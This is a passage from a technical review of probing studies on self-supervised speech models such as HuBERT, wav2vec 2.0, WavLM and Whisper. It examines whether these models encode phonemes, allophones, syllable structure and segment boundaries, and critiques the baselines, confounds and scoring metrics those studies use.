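The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For two classes, this is the probability that the probe ranks a random example of the right class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the HuBERT trained on speech, both probes' scores rose from near chance to high values within the first few convolutional layers, dipped at the last convolutional layer, then stayed close to 1 in the transformer. The non-speech network did nearly as well, but the random network's transformer layers did far worse.

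Near-perfect scores on both groupings are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a layer keeps the stops of *peak*, *speak* and *beak* in three separate clusters and the sounds of the third class in a fourth cluster. In a space of 768 dimensions, a linear probe can almost always join any two of these clusters and separate them from the rest, so it would succeed on both the phonemic and the phonetic grouping even if the layer favoured neither.

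The test is harder when it uses only the few principal components that Martin and colleagues selected with their control tests. They kept 16 for both the speech-trained HuBERT and the random network, so training must account for HuBERT's higher scores. HuBERT's phonemic score was higher than its phonetic score in the late convolutional and early transformer layers. The gap narrowed in later layers, perhaps because predicting short masked frames requires phonetic detail.

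The other two networks showed the phonemic advantage as well, although neither had any opportunity to learn the phonemes of English, so the advantage may not show that HuBERT groups sounds by phoneme. Martin and colleagues did not expect this result and suspect that their single speaker's voice onset times caused it. They also take the small difference between the two kinds of score as a sign of remaining confounds.

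A sharper test would train a probe only on *peak* and *beak*, then apply it to *speak*. If the probe classified the stop in *speak* as /p/, that stop would have to share something with the [pʰ] of *peak* that the stop in *beak* lacks. The probe could not have learned to use the preceding [s] as a cue, because neither training word contains [s].

### Ambiguous and altered sounds

Another approach, drawn from experiments on human listeners, is to keep a sound the same and change the sounds around it. English words can begin with *tr* but not *tl*, and with *sl* but not *sr*. When listeners hear a sound halfway between /l/ and /r/, they tend to report /r/ after a [t] and /l/ after an [s]. *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models* (de Heer Kloots and Zuidema, 2024) tests wav2vec 2.0 for the same bias, using synthesized series of syllables that change from /l/ to /r/ in 11 steps,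 with different consonants in front.

They compared each ambiguous sound $X$ with the clear /l/ and /r/ at the two ends of its series. With $D$ as the cosine distance between averaged activations, the similarity to /r/ is

$$\mathrm{sim}(X,R)=1-\frac{D(X,R)}{D(X,R)+D(X,L)}$$

This is 0.5 when $X$ is equally far from both ends. At the output layer of a version fine-tuned for speech recognition, the sound became closer to /r/ at step 4 after [t], but only at step 6 after [s]. The bias appeared around the fourth transformer layer. The network trained only on unlabelled speech showed a weaker bias.

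Ordinary probes would not have revealed this bias. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema also trained logistic probes to separate clear examples of /l/ and /r/ in TIMIT. The probes reached 90 to 99 percent accuracy on all the trained networks and 62 to 71 percent on untrained ones. One of the trained networks had learned from acoustic scenes instead of speech, and it showed no clear bias between [t] and [s]. High accuracy on clear sounds therefore does not require knowledge of how English combines phonemes. The researchers tested the bias on only one contrast, in two synthetic voices, and they call their experiments exploratory.

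When people say *clean pan*, they often close their lips early for the [p], which turns the /n/ into an [m]. In *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models*, Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024) played such phrases to a wav2vec 2.0 recognizer, which sometimes transcribed the intended *clean* and sometimes the literal *cleam*. They then trained logistic probes on TIMIT to separate /n/ from /m/ and applied them to the altered consonant at every layer.

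The probes favoured /m/ in every layer when the transcript contained *cleam*, but when it contained *clean*, they favoured /m/ in the early and middle layers and /n/ in the final ones. The pronounced phone and the intended phoneme could therefore be decoded from the same network at different depths. The middle-layer result is more informative than the final-layer one, because the transcript is computed from the final layers and should be expected to agree with them.

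The recognizer may not need a phoneme category to change [m] to /n/, because *cleam* is not a word. It also restored the intended consonant in 40 percent of phrases like "clea[m] spoon", where the next sound gives the speaker no reason to produce an [m]. It restored the consonant much less often when the altered form was itself a word, as in *rum* for *run*. Pouw and colleagues conclude that the recognizer relies on words as well as on neighbouring sounds.

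The output a network is trained to produce may also determine how much phonetic detail it retains. *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models* (2025) confirms that wav2vec's activations preserve differences between variants of the same unit. Optimizing the representations for word recognition removed much of this information. The difference between [pʰ] and [p] may be of little use for that task if both always lead to the same word.

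### Dropped and missing sounds

In African American English, as in other varieties of English, speakers may drop the final [t] of *test* or reduce clusters such as /nt/ and /nd/ to [n]. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* collected 6,760 examples of seven clusters, about half of them reduced, from recordings made in Washington, DC and Detroit. The Montreal Forced Aligner labeled each example as reduced or not by choosing between a full and a shortened dictionary entry for the word. The study then probed wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper's encoder.

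One set of probes predicted whether the speaker had dropped the final stop. On new speakers, accuracy was typically between 70 and 80 percent. In wav2vec 2.0 it peaked at layer 5 and rose again around layer 9, while in Whisper it rose and then levelled off. Probes given only the frames of the first consonant of the final cluster also did well, and improved when given more of that consonant. The [s] of *test* thus seems to contain some information about whether a [t] follows.

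The other probes tested whether a dropped stop could still be identified. Reduced /nt/ and reduced /nd/ both end in [n], so the probe learned from these [n]s which cluster the word should have. The study then tested it on words in which speakers had pronounced the whole cluster. Accuracy peaked at 93.5 percent for wav2vec 2.0 and 95 percent for Whisper, both around layer 9. Probes trained on full clusters did about as well, and control probes with shuffled labels scored 46 to 53 percent.

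The study concludes from these results that both networks represent a reduced cluster as a systematic variant of the full one. It explains the lower score for detecting reduction in the same way, since a probe will have trouble separating reduced and full forms if they lie close together. A simpler explanation is the quality of the labels. A word's spelling shows whether its cluster is /nt/ or /nd/, but the aligner had to detect a missing stop from the audio. Each aligner error lowers the detection score that even a perfect probe could reach.

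A probe could also raise its restoration score by memorizing words, learning for example that *went* has /t/ and *hand* has /d/. The study used different speakers for training and testing, but the same words could appear in both, with up to 100 examples of each. More than 90 percent of words can be identified from the best layers of wav2vec 2.0, so those layers contain the information a probe would need to do this. The shuffled-label control cannot detect this kind of memorizing.

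Real traces of the stop may also contribute, since English speakers shorten vowels and nasals before /t/. Testing on held-out words would show how well a probe can detect the stop from these traces without help from familiar words.

Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen (2025), in *Under the Hood*, addressed part of this problem by including invented words. They took 30 words such as *abdominal* and 30 counterparts such as *gobflominal*. In each, they covered one consonant ([m], [n], [l] or English r) with noise, replaced it with noise, or replaced it with silence. They then ran probes for place of articulation, manner of articulation and voicing on the frames where the consonant had been.

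Larger versions of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper retained some information about the missing consonant. When the consonant was absent, probes of wav2vec 2.0 did better than probes of Whisper's encoder on all three features. In wav2vec 2.0, the probe's odds of identifying manner correctly were about 2.5 times as high in real words as in invented ones, and its odds for place were about 1.8 times as high. In Whisper's encoder, the difference between real and invented words was negligible.

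Noise and silence affected the networks differently from human listeners. People tend to hear a missing sound if noise fills the gap, but not if the gap is silent. In both networks, replacing the consonant with noise did more damage than replacing it with silence. Silence did the least damage when Gessinger and colleagues cut out only the consonant itself and left its traces in the neighbouring sounds. The probes could then use these traces, known as coarticulation, as well as any information about words that the networks encoded.

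### Three phones in one frame

A probe can find a consonant where the audio has none because each frame also contains information about its neighbours. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* examined how the larger versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM arrange this information. For a frame in the [p] of *speak*, the proposed structure is roughly

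$$h\approx u^{-1}_{[s]}+u^{0}_{[p]}+u^{+1}_{[i]}+\text{other information}$$

where the superscripts mark the previous, current and next phone. If the three terms point in different directions, a probe can tell that the [s] came before the [p], even though a single vector holds both.

The study builds on the phone arithmetic of Choi and colleagues, whose 2026 paper tested whether [b] is close to [d] − [t] + [p]. Subtracting [t] from [d] should leave a direction for voicing, and adding that direction to [p] should give [b]. The analogy succeeds if the computed vector is more similar to real examples of [b] than other phones are on average, but less similar than two examples of [b] are to each other. On TIMIT, 94 percent of 236 sets of four phones succeeded at HuBERT's last layer, compared with 19 percent for MFCCs and none for log-Mel features.

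The test is fairly easy to pass, because the comparison is with an average phone rather than the phone most similar to [b]. Results also vary between networks when the language is new to them. On recordings from 95 languages other than English, WavLM passed 93 percent of the tests, HuBERT 45 percent and wav2vec 2.0 39 percent.

To find directions for neighbouring phones, the later study took the middle frame of each phone and sorted these frames by the properties of the phone before, at or after that point. The voicing direction for the previous phone, for instance, is a difference between two averages:

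$$v^{-1}_{\text{voice}}=\mathbb E[h\mid\text{previous phone voiced}]-\mathbb E[h\mid\text{previous phone unvoiced}]$$

The matching direction for the current phone, $v^{0}_{\text{voice}}$, comes from the same frames sorted by the current phone. The study computed these directions for eight features at five positions, from two phones back to two phones ahead, and measured the cosine similarity between them.

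Directions for different positions were nearly orthogonal, but this alone is weak evidence, because two random directions in 1,024 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.025. The relations within each position are harder to explain by chance. At every position, the directions for high and low vowels pointed away from each other, and those for related consonant features, such as nasality and voicing, pointed partly the same way. The network seems to repeat the same phonological layout at each position. The directions also became shorter with distance from the current phone, so more distant neighbours have less influence on the frame.

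The phone analogies confirmed that neighbouring phones can be recovered from a frame. Using only the middle frame of the current phone, some analogies worked for the previous and next phones, mainly in later layers, but hardly any worked for phones two places away. The study also tested the reverse, looking for a given phone in frames from the phones around it. In WavLM, the success rate was high within the phone itself, lower in the adjacent phones and close to zero beyond them.

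A probe can decode a phone from a frame in which a different phone is spoken. If a researcher labels the frames of [s] in *speak* with the next phone instead of the current one, for example, a probe can learn to predict /p/ from them. An ordinary phone probe, trained to predict the current phone, avoids this mistake as long as it relies on the directions that encode that phone. But neighbouring phones are statistically related, so a probe trained only for accuracy will also use the directions that encode the neighbours when they help.

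The same problem affects attempts to find allophones. *Leveraging Allophony in Self-Supervised Speech Models for Atypical Pronunciation Assessment* (2025) sorted the vectors of each phoneme into 32 clusters and used mutual information to measure how much a vector's cluster revealed about the types of sound on either side of the phoneme. The score was higher for WavLM and XLS-R, a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0, than for MFCCs or Mel spectrograms. The paper takes this as evidence that the models capture allophones, but the measure uses the neighbouring sounds as a proxy for pronunciation. If a vector contains directions for the previous and next phones, its cluster can reveal them even when the speaker pronounces the phoneme the same way every time.

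Position-dependent directions also suggest another explanation for the aspiration results. English words do not begin with /sb/, so a lip stop that follows an initial [s] can only be /p/. In *speak*, the frames of the stop encode both the lip stop and the preceding [s], and a linear probe can combine the two. The third class of Martin and colleagues rules out a probe that relies only on [s], but not one that combines [s] with the stop. A network could therefore pass the phonemic test by encoding phones and their order, without a single category for the p of *peak* and the p of *speak*.

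## Testing for syllables

Researchers usually compute syllable labels from phone labels, so a network that encodes phones and their order already contains most of the information needed to predict syllables. A high score on a syllable probe is therefore weak evidence that the network represents syllables as units of their own.

### Uncertain labels and rare syllables

Linguists disagree about how to define and count syllables and where to put their boundaries (Shams, Gessinger and Carson-Berndsen, 2024, *Uncovering Syllable Constituents in the Self-Attention-Based Speech Representations of Whisper*). A common rule for dividing words, onset maximization, assigns as many of the consonants between two vowels to the later syllable as the language allows at the start of a syllable. English syllables can begin with *bl* but not with *bn*, so the rule gives *o-blige* but *ob-noxious*. It also gives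 *le-mon*, although some linguists assign the [m] to the first syllable or to both.

Software usually applies such rules to the phones of one word at a time, so it cannot produce a syllable that spans two words. It can also miss syllables that have no vowel, such as the second syllable of *button*, which many speakers pronounce as just [n]. TIMIT's original labels distinguish this [n] from ordinary [n], but the 39-phone set merges them, so a rule that looks for vowels finds only one syllable in *button*. In *findsylls*, a toolkit for finding syllables, Vázquez Martínez (2026) treats rule-based labels as a consistent reference for comparing methods, not as the truth about where syllables end.

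There are also far more syllables than phones. *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* (Kamper, 2026) counted 39 phones but 13,656 different syllables in the 960 hours of LibriSpeech, and 2,270 of those syllables occurred only once. A linear classifier with one output per syllable would need about 10.5 million parameters on a 768-dimensional layer and would have only one training example for many of its outputs.

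### Four targets

A probe for syllable count uses regression to predict the number of syllables in a word or utterance. It can use duration as a shortcut, since longer recordings tend to contain more syllables. Kamper's figures imply about 3.8 per second. A fair test compares words of similar duration that have the same number of phones but different numbers of syllables, such as *strike* (one syllable) and *window* (two), which have five phones each. It should also include a baseline that counts peaks in loudness.

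A researcher can train a linear classifier to identify common syllables. An ABX test or clustering suits rarer ones better, because neither needs a separate output for every syllable. De Heer Kloots and colleagues used 20 recordings of each of 100 Dutch syllables and computed silhouette scores after LDA. They took every syllable from a longer word, so that recognizing a syllable was not the same as recognizing a whole word.

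A probe for syllable type, such as CV or CVC, needs to be tested on syllables it was not trained on. The Dutch study did this, but a probe could still use the phones to narrow down the syllable type. The vowel is schwa ([ə], the weak vowel at the start of *about*) in all five of the study's CV syllables, all five of its CCV syllables and all of its CVC syllables. A probe that detects schwa can therefore rule out many of the other types, even for a new syllable. Using the same range of vowels for every type would remove this shortcut.

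For the last target, the probe classifies each phone by its position in the syllable, as onset, nucleus or coda. A probe can find nearly all the nuclei just by detecting vowels, so consonants that occur as both onsets and codas, such as the [t] in *top* and *pot*, are more informative.

### Onsets, nuclei and codas in Whisper

Shams and colleagues tested whether two versions of Whisper's base model, one trained on many languages and one on English only, encode a phone's position in the syllable. Each version has an encoder with six transformer layers. They averaged the activations for each phone in TIMIT and used a rule-based program to label the phones as onset, nucleus or coda. For each layer, they trained one MLP with 200 hidden neurons to predict these labels and another to distinguish vowels, consonants and silence.

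In the multilingual model, accuracy on the syllable labels rose from 91.1 percent in the first layer to 95.7 percent in the last. In the English-only model it rose from 90.3 to 96.0 percent. In every layer, the probes found nuclei most reliably, and most of the improvement came from onsets and codas.

These scores have no acoustic or untrained baseline, but a rough one can be estimated from LibriSpeech, which has 2.57 phones per syllable, so about 39 percent of its phones are nuclei. A probe that recognized every vowel and guessed at random between onset and coda for the other phones would be right about 70 percent of the time. Recognizing every vowel is a reasonable assumption here because the vowel probes found more than 95 percent of them in every layer. The relevant result is therefore the gain from 70 percent to 91 percent or more, and a probe can get much of that gain from the neighbouring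 phones. For example, under the labeling rule, a consonant between two vowels in the same word is always an onset if English allows it to begin a syllable.

Shams and colleagues also switched off individual attention heads. Each layer has eight, and each head computes its own weighted mixture of the frames. The researchers set one head's weights to zero, recomputed the activations and applied the existing probes. In the first layer, removing the most important head cut accuracy from 91.1 to 45.2 percent in the multilingual model and from 90.3 to 53.9 percent in the English-only one. In the last layer, removing any single head changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

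Removing a local head, one that mostly attends to the current frame and its nearest neighbours, reduced accuracy more than removing a head that picks out particular frames elsewhere. In the multilingual model's first layer, accuracy fell to between 65 and 72 percent without a local head, but only to between 83 and 87 percent without one of the other kind. The head whose removal did the most damage in each model mixed the two patterns. Removing one head in the English-only model barely affected the probe's success at detecting nuclei but clearly harmed its success at detecting vowels. Shams and colleagues conclude that the syllable probe depends more on timing information than on recognizing vowels.

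Two other explanations are possible. The probes were trained on the intact network, so they may fail on altered activations even if the information is still there. Retraining them after each removal would test this. Heads that attend to nearby frames also bring in information about the neighbouring phones, which the labeling rule uses to separate onsets from codas.

### Syllable blocks in VG-HuBERT

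Researchers can also look for syllables without training a probe on labels. Peng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Syllable Discovery and Cross-Lingual Generalization in a Visually Grounded, Self-Supervised Speech Model*, did this with VG-HuBERT, a version of HuBERT trained to match spoken captions with photographs. They took the dot product of the activation vectors for every pair of frames in a recording and arranged these similarities $s_{uv}$ in a square matrix. In VG-HuBERT, the matrix has bright blocks along its diagonal. Each block is a run of frames that resemble one another and roughly matches a syllable. The blocks are barely visible in HuBERT.

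To find the edges of the blocks automatically, Peng and colleagues divided the frames into $K$ consecutive segments $A_1,\dots,A_K$ so as to minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_{u\in A_i,\,v\notin A_i}s_{uv}}{\sum_{u\in A_i}\sum_{v}s_{uv}}$$

Each fraction is the share of a segment's total similarity that links it to frames outside the segment. The method sets the number of segments from the recording's length and an assumed duration per syllable, so it is given an approximate syllable rate in advance. It starts with too many segments and then merges very similar neighbours. Peng and colleagues then averaged the frames in each segment and sorted the averages into 4,096 clusters.

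The results were compared with rule-based syllables on held-out captions. The F1 scores below, in percent, account for both missed and false boundaries and allow an error of up to 50 milliseconds. Only syllables from longer words are considered, and a syllable counts as detected if at least one cluster identifies it with an F1 above 50 percent.

| Method | Boundary F1 | Syllables detected |
|---|---|---|
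| HuBERT | 45.1 | 522 |
| HuBERT, trained further on the captions' audio | 46.4 | 519 |
| Oscillator, a signal-processing method | 57.6 | not applicable |
| VG-HuBERT | 60.3 | 902 |

The second row rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that VG-HuBERT did better because its training data included the spoken captions. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to training with images. VG-HuBERT's best layer for syllables was the ninth of 12, while HuBERT's scores hardly varied between layers.

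However, VG-HuBERT beat the oscillator by only 2.7 points, even though the oscillator learns nothing from speech and just follows the rhythm of the signal's loudness. On Estonian conversations, VG-HuBERT had an F1 of 79, compared with 75 for the researchers' own run of the oscillator and 69 for HuBERT. Rules about which consonants can begin an English syllable would be of limited use in Estonian, but syllables are linked to loudness and voicing in both languages. A general acoustic cue could therefore explain the Estonian result at least as well as knowledge of English syllables.

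### Networks trained to produce syllable-sized units

Several newer models divide speech into syllable-sized pieces because language models work more efficiently with five units per second than with 50 frames. *Sylber* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2025) justifies the extra training this requires by arguing that existing speech representations lack syllabic structure.

Baade, Peng and Harwath (2024), in *SyllableLM*, began with an ordinary HuBERT. They hid one second of audio at a time and moved the hidden stretch along the recording. Once the start of a syllable becomes audible, HuBERT should find the rest easier to predict, so changes in its predictions give rough boundaries. A second network, the student, then learned to minimize

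$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big\lVert x_t-\frac{1}{|G(t)|}\sum_{s\in G(t)}y_s\Big\rVert^2$$

where $x_t$ is the student's vector for frame $t$, $G(t)$ is the segment containing that frame, and $y_s$ are the vectors of a fixed teacher network. The student thus learns to give every frame in a segment the same vector, the segment's average. Baade and colleagues used the student to find better boundaries and repeated the training.

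*Sylber 2.0* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 102 languages. In the first of four stages, a multilingual HuBERT learned to give similar vectors to differently distorted versions of the same audio, which produced rough syllable blocks. Later stages trained it on segment averages and added a boundary detector. The finished model uses an average of 4.8 units per second, ranging from 3.2 to 6.4 across languages.

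The extra training explicitly makes the frames within a segment alike, so finding syllable blocks in these models is not evidence that ordinary training produces them. The developer also chooses the segment size. When Baade and colleagues set their method to 8.33 units per second, its boundaries matched phones better than syllables (F1 of 72.0 versus 63.5). At 4.3 units per second, the boundaries matched words slightly better than syllables (74.0 versus 73.2).

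SD-HuBERT is a less clear-cut case. Its extra training assigns a category to each whole utterance without marking segments within it, yet syllable blocks appear in its ninth layer. Komatsu, Kawakita and colleagues (2026), in *Speaker-Disentangled Chunk-Wise Regression for Syllabic Tokenization*, found that knowing an utterance's category removes 61 percent of the uncertainty about who is speaking. Syllable blocks can therefore arise in a network whose training favours information about voices. But because SD-HuBERT had this extra training, its syllable blocks do not show what HuBERT had learned beforehand.

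To find out what ordinary training produces, researchers have to test networks that have had no extra training. On LibriSpeech, Baade and colleagues got a boundary F1 of 47.3 from HuBERT's similarity matrix and 59.6 from changes in the same network's predictions. Their HuBERT-based student reached 70.9 after the extra training.

In *ZeroSyl*, Visser, Malan and colleagues (2026) found an even stronger signal in WavLM Large without changing its weights. They computed the length of each frame's vector in layer 13, smoothed the values over three frames and placed a boundary at each prominent peak. This gave an F1 of 72, compared with 69 for Sylber and 75 for the best version of SyllableLM. Measuring the distance between adjacent frames in the same layer gave only 64. They chose the layer and the other settings with labeled development data, so the method still relied on some labels. They leave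 open why the vectors get longer at syllable boundaries.

These results weaken the claim that ordinary speech networks lack syllabic structure. HuBERT's frames contained information about syllable timing even though they did not form clear blocks. VG-HuBERT's advantage in the matrix test may come more from how its vectors are arranged than from what can be decoded from them.

### Phones and loudness as shortcuts

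Vowels are usually louder than the consonants around them, so each syllable tends to produce a peak in loudness. Räsänen classes loudness-based division into syllable-like pieces as signal processing that a model of an infant learner can have from the start. Vázquez Martínez measured how far this cue goes on seven collections of English, Spanish and Kono, a language of Sierra Leone. The scores are F1 in percent, with a tolerance of 50 milliseconds:

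| Method | Nuclei | Boundaries | Whole syllables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaks in a loudness curve | 91.2 | 60.6 | 37.1 |
| VG-HuBERT | 83.0 | 65.0 | 37.6 |
| Sylber | 93.3 | 63.1 | 45.7 |

About 69 percent of the syllables come from LibriSpeech, so the averages mainly describe English read aloud. The loudness curve found syllable nuclei better than VG-HuBERT did and nearly as well as Sylber. A probe that counts syllables therefore needs to beat a count of loudness peaks before we can credit its success to anything the network learned. The networks found boundaries better than the loudness curve did, but the results also depended on the algorithm that places the boundaries. Applying ordinary peak detection to Sylber's similarity scores raised its boundary F1 from 63.1 to 69.9, a larger gain than Sylber's original lead over the loudness curve.

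A probe cannot distinguish *tap* from *pat* by loudness, but it can by their phones. It may identify the syllable simply by adding up evidence for [t], [æ] and [p]. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* found that each frame holds the previous, current and next phones in separate directions, so a probe can also get their order right. It can use the same directions to detect that a consonant comes just before a vowel and is probably an onset.

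### Holding the phones constant

A stricter test would use phrases with the same phones but a different syllable division, such as *gray tape* and *great ape*. The [t] is an onset in the first phrase and a coda in the second. A probe that receives only the sequence of phones could do no better than chance at telling them apart, because its input would be identical for both. The number of loudness peaks should not help either, since both phrases have two vowels.

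The two phrases still sound slightly different, since English speakers usually aspirate the [t] of *tape*. To keep a probe from learning this cue, a researcher could train it on onsets and codas with other consonants, such as [m], [n] and [l], and then test it on the [t]. Success would suggest that the network marks syllable position similarly across consonants. Training the same probe on acoustic features and on an untrained network's activations would show how much of this information was already in the sound.

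In these phrases, however, the syllable boundary is also a word boundary. French phrases can separate the two. *Petite amie* ("girlfriend") and *petit tamis* ("small sieve") have the same phones, and speakers normally divide both as *pe-ti-ta-mi*, but the [t] before *a* belongs to the first word in one phrase and to the second word in the other. A probe that detects syllable position should classify this [t] as an onset in both phrases, while one that relies on word boundaries should classify it differently in each.

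None of the syllable studies described here ran either comparison. A cheaper option for existing recordings is residualization, which subtracts the part of each activation that a regression can predict from known labels. If $z$ codes the previous, current and next phones, the researcher fits a matrix $B$ and probes what remains:

$$r=h-Bz$$

If $z$ codes the three phones separately, the regression removes only their separate contributions. Whether a consonant is an onset depends on the combination of phones, so $r$ may still contain the shortcut. Giving every three-phone sequence its own code also removes the combinations, but the sequence often determines the syllable position. The only useful examples left are sequences that occur with more than one syllable division, as in *gray tape* and *great ape*, and a corpus would need enough of them to train and test a probe.

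## Testing for boundaries between phones, syllables and words

*Gray tape* and *great ape* contain the same phones, but the word boundary falls in a different place. Boundary probes test whether a network's activations encode when such boundaries occur, regardless of which units are on either side.

### Two ways to find boundaries

One method is to label each frame that contains a boundary as positive and all other frames as negative, then train a probe to predict the labels from the activations. Tanibata and colleagues gave their probe one frame at a time. A wider window can help, because a boundary is a difference between what comes before and after it. Muthu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave a linear probe a window of four frames in *Analyzing Speech Condition Effects in Dysarthric ASR*.

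Peak picking needs no trained classifier. If activations change slowly within a unit and quickly between units, their rate of change should peak at the boundaries. Pasad and colleagues used this method to look for words. They computed the distance between adjacent frames,

$$g_t=d(h_{t+1},h_t)$$

and smoothed the curve with a moving average over a window of a few frames. They then placed a boundary at every peak whose prominence exceeded a threshold. A peak's prominence is how far the curve has to fall before it can rise to a higher peak.

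A shorter window or a lower threshold produces more boundaries. Malan, van Niekerk and Kamper (2025), in *Should Top-Down Clustering Affect Boundaries in Unsupervised Word Discovery?*, applied the method to HuBERT's activations for LibriSpeech recordings. With their usual settings, they found 52 percent of the word boundaries, and 42 percent of the boundaries they predicted were correct. With a three-frame window and a threshold close to zero, they found 72 percent of the word boundaries, but only 30 percent of their predictions were correct.

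Choosing good settings usually requires knowing the true boundaries. Suppose a researcher tries every combination of window and threshold on the test recordings and reports the best score. Adjusting two settings is not enough to reproduce thousands of boundaries, so a high score is still good evidence that the activations contain boundary information. However, it does not show that the method can segment new speech. Someone with unlabelled recordings of another language would have no true boundaries to tune on, and the same settings might work badly on those recordings.

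### Scoring the guesses

A predicted boundary counts as a hit if it falls within a set tolerance of a true boundary. Most phone and word studies allow 20 milliseconds on either side, while many syllable studies allow 50. The wider tolerance can raise scores considerably. In *Unsupervised Speech Recognition at the Syllable Level* (2026), three methods of finding syllable boundaries had F-scores of 0.54 to 0.62 at 50 milliseconds and only 0.29 to 0.31 at 20.

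For boundaries, precision is the share of guesses that are hits, and recall is the share of true boundaries that the guesses hit. The F-score combines the two in the same way as the F1 of a single class. Over-segmentation (OS) compares the number of guesses with the number of true boundaries:

$$\text{OS}=\frac{\text{guesses}}{\text{true boundaries}}-1$$

Räsänen, Laine and Altosaar (2009), in *An Improved Speech Segmentation Quality Measure*, showed that F has a weakness when boundaries are close together. In TIMIT, 45 percent of the audio lies within 20 milliseconds of a phone boundary, so randomly placed extra guesses often count as hits. They proposed the R-value, which penalizes extra guesses more heavily:

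$$r_1=\sqrt{(1-\text{recall})^2+\text{OS}^2},\qquad r_2=\frac{\text{recall}-1-\text{OS}}{\sqrt2}$$

$$R=1-\frac{|r_1|+|r_2|}{2}$$

The distance $r_1$ measures how far the result is from perfect recall with the right number of predicted boundaries, and $r_2$ measures how far it is from a result with no false boundaries. A perfect segmentation has an R-value of 1, and heavy over-segmentation can make the value negative.

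Suppose a recording has 100 true boundaries and a probe makes 120 guesses, 80 of them correct. Precision is 80/120, or 0.67, and recall is 0.80, so F is 0.73. Over-segmentation is 0.20. $r_1$ and the absolute value of $r_2$ are both 0.283, so the R-value is 0.72. F and the R-value are close here because the probe makes only slightly too many guesses.

Scores also depend on the rule for counting hits. In TIMIT, 21.9 percent of boundaries are less than 40 milliseconds from another, so one guess can fall within the tolerance of two boundaries. *Phoneme Segmentation Using Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Strgar and Harwath, 2022) distinguishes strict scoring, which pairs each guess with at most one boundary, from lenient scoring, which allows double counting. Lenient scoring raised the paper's results by 3 to 4 percentage points for models trained on true boundaries and by 5 to 7 points for models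 trained without them. Strgar and Harwath concluded from published code that earlier leading systems had used lenient scoring.

### What blind guesses can score

Suppose phones last 65 milliseconds and a program places a boundary every 40 milliseconds without using the audio. No point in the recording is more than 20 milliseconds from a guess, so the program finds every boundary. If no two boundaries share a guess, there are 65/40, or 1.625, guesses for each boundary. Precision is then 0.615 and recall is 1:

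$$F=\frac{2\times0.615\times1}{0.615+1}\approx0.76,\qquad R=1-\frac{0.625+0.442}{2}\approx0.47$$

This is an illustration, since real phones vary in length and the boundaries of short ones would share guesses. The result also depends on the average phone length. *Towards Visually Grounded Sub-Word Speech Unit Discovery* (Harwath and Glass, 2019) gives an average of 82 milliseconds for TIMIT. At that length, the same grid makes 2.05 guesses per boundary, F falls to 0.66 and the R-value falls to 0.10.

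However, *Blind phoneme segmentation with temporal prediction errors* (2016) reports better results than this for evenly spaced guesses on the real TIMIT recordings, with an F of 0.76 and an R-value of 0.50. When each boundary had a separate tolerance window, the scores were 0.71 and 0.47. Rounding to frames probably explains the high values. With 10-millisecond frames, a tolerance of two frames on either side covers five frames, so guesses can be 50 milliseconds apart and still fall within tolerance of every boundary. With that spacing and 82-millisecond phones, the calculation gives an F of 0.76 and an R-value of 0.45, close to the first pair of measured scores.

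A phone-boundary F near 0.76 is therefore weak evidence by itself. Tanibata and colleagues' probes scored 0.76 on the fully trained HuBERT and 0.79 on wav2vec 2.0, with an allowed error of one 20-millisecond frame on either side. With that tolerance, guessing a boundary at every third frame could match any real boundary. For 82-millisecond phones, these regular guesses would have an F of about 0.85 if no two boundaries shared a guess. Some boundaries do share one, which lowers the figure, but perhaps not below 0.76. The probes may well have learned more than regular guessing would achieve. Precision, recall and the R-value would help to show whether they did, especially as balanced class weights encourage a probe to predict too many boundaries.

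The R-value needs a baseline too. A program that guesses a boundary every 82 milliseconds, which matches the true boundary rate, gets a precision and recall of 0.49 and an R-value of 0.56. The safest control is therefore a grid of evenly spaced guesses, with the same number of guesses as the probe makes.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Evaluating Dynamic-Rate Speech Codec Boundaries*, ran this control on methods that divide speech into segments for compression. Most of the methods used activations from the speech recognizer SenseVoice. All made about 6.25 guesses per second on TIMIT, with a tolerance of 40 milliseconds:

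| Boundaries | F of even grid | Best F of six methods |
|---|---|---|
| Phonemes | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Syllables | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Words | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The segments scored higher on phonemes than on words, but the grid scored nearly as high as they did on phonemes. The segments matched syllables and words much better than the grid did. With activations from HuBERT and WavLM, by contrast, the gains over the grid were larger for phonemes than for syllables and words.

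### Phone boundaries

Harwath and Glass studied a convolutional network trained to match photographs with 400,000 spoken captions. They noticed that activity in its second layer rose and fell over time. To measure this, they computed the length of the layer's activation vector at each frame:

$$e_t=\sqrt{\sum_{f=1}^{256}A_{t,f}^2}$$

where $A_{t,f}$ is the output of filter $f$ at frame $t$. On the TIMIT test set, the peaks of this curve matched phone boundaries with a precision of 0.89, a recall of 0.71 and an F of 0.79. These figures correspond to an R-value of 0.79. A blind guess would be right only about half the time, so the peaks clearly carry information about phone boundaries.

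Harwath and Glass chose the smoothing and peak threshold that gave the best F on the test set itself, although they report that the exact settings mattered little. A more serious problem is that they did not include an untrained baseline, because the sound itself changes at most phone boundaries. They did compare the peaks with three earlier methods that use only acoustic features, which had somewhat lower F-scores. The best of these came from the 2016 study of blind segmentation, which sorted MFCC frames into eight categories and estimated how likely each category was to follow the previous ones. It placed boundaries where the next category was unexpected and reached an F of 0.78 and an R-value of 0.80 on TIMIT, or 0.74 and 0.76 with separate tolerance windows. The network's peaks may therefore reflect little more than abrupt changes in the audio.

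The peaks seem to matter for how the rest of the network performs. When Harwath and Glass passed on only the peak frames, about one in twelve, the network retrieved images and captions better than it did with the same number of random or evenly spaced frames.

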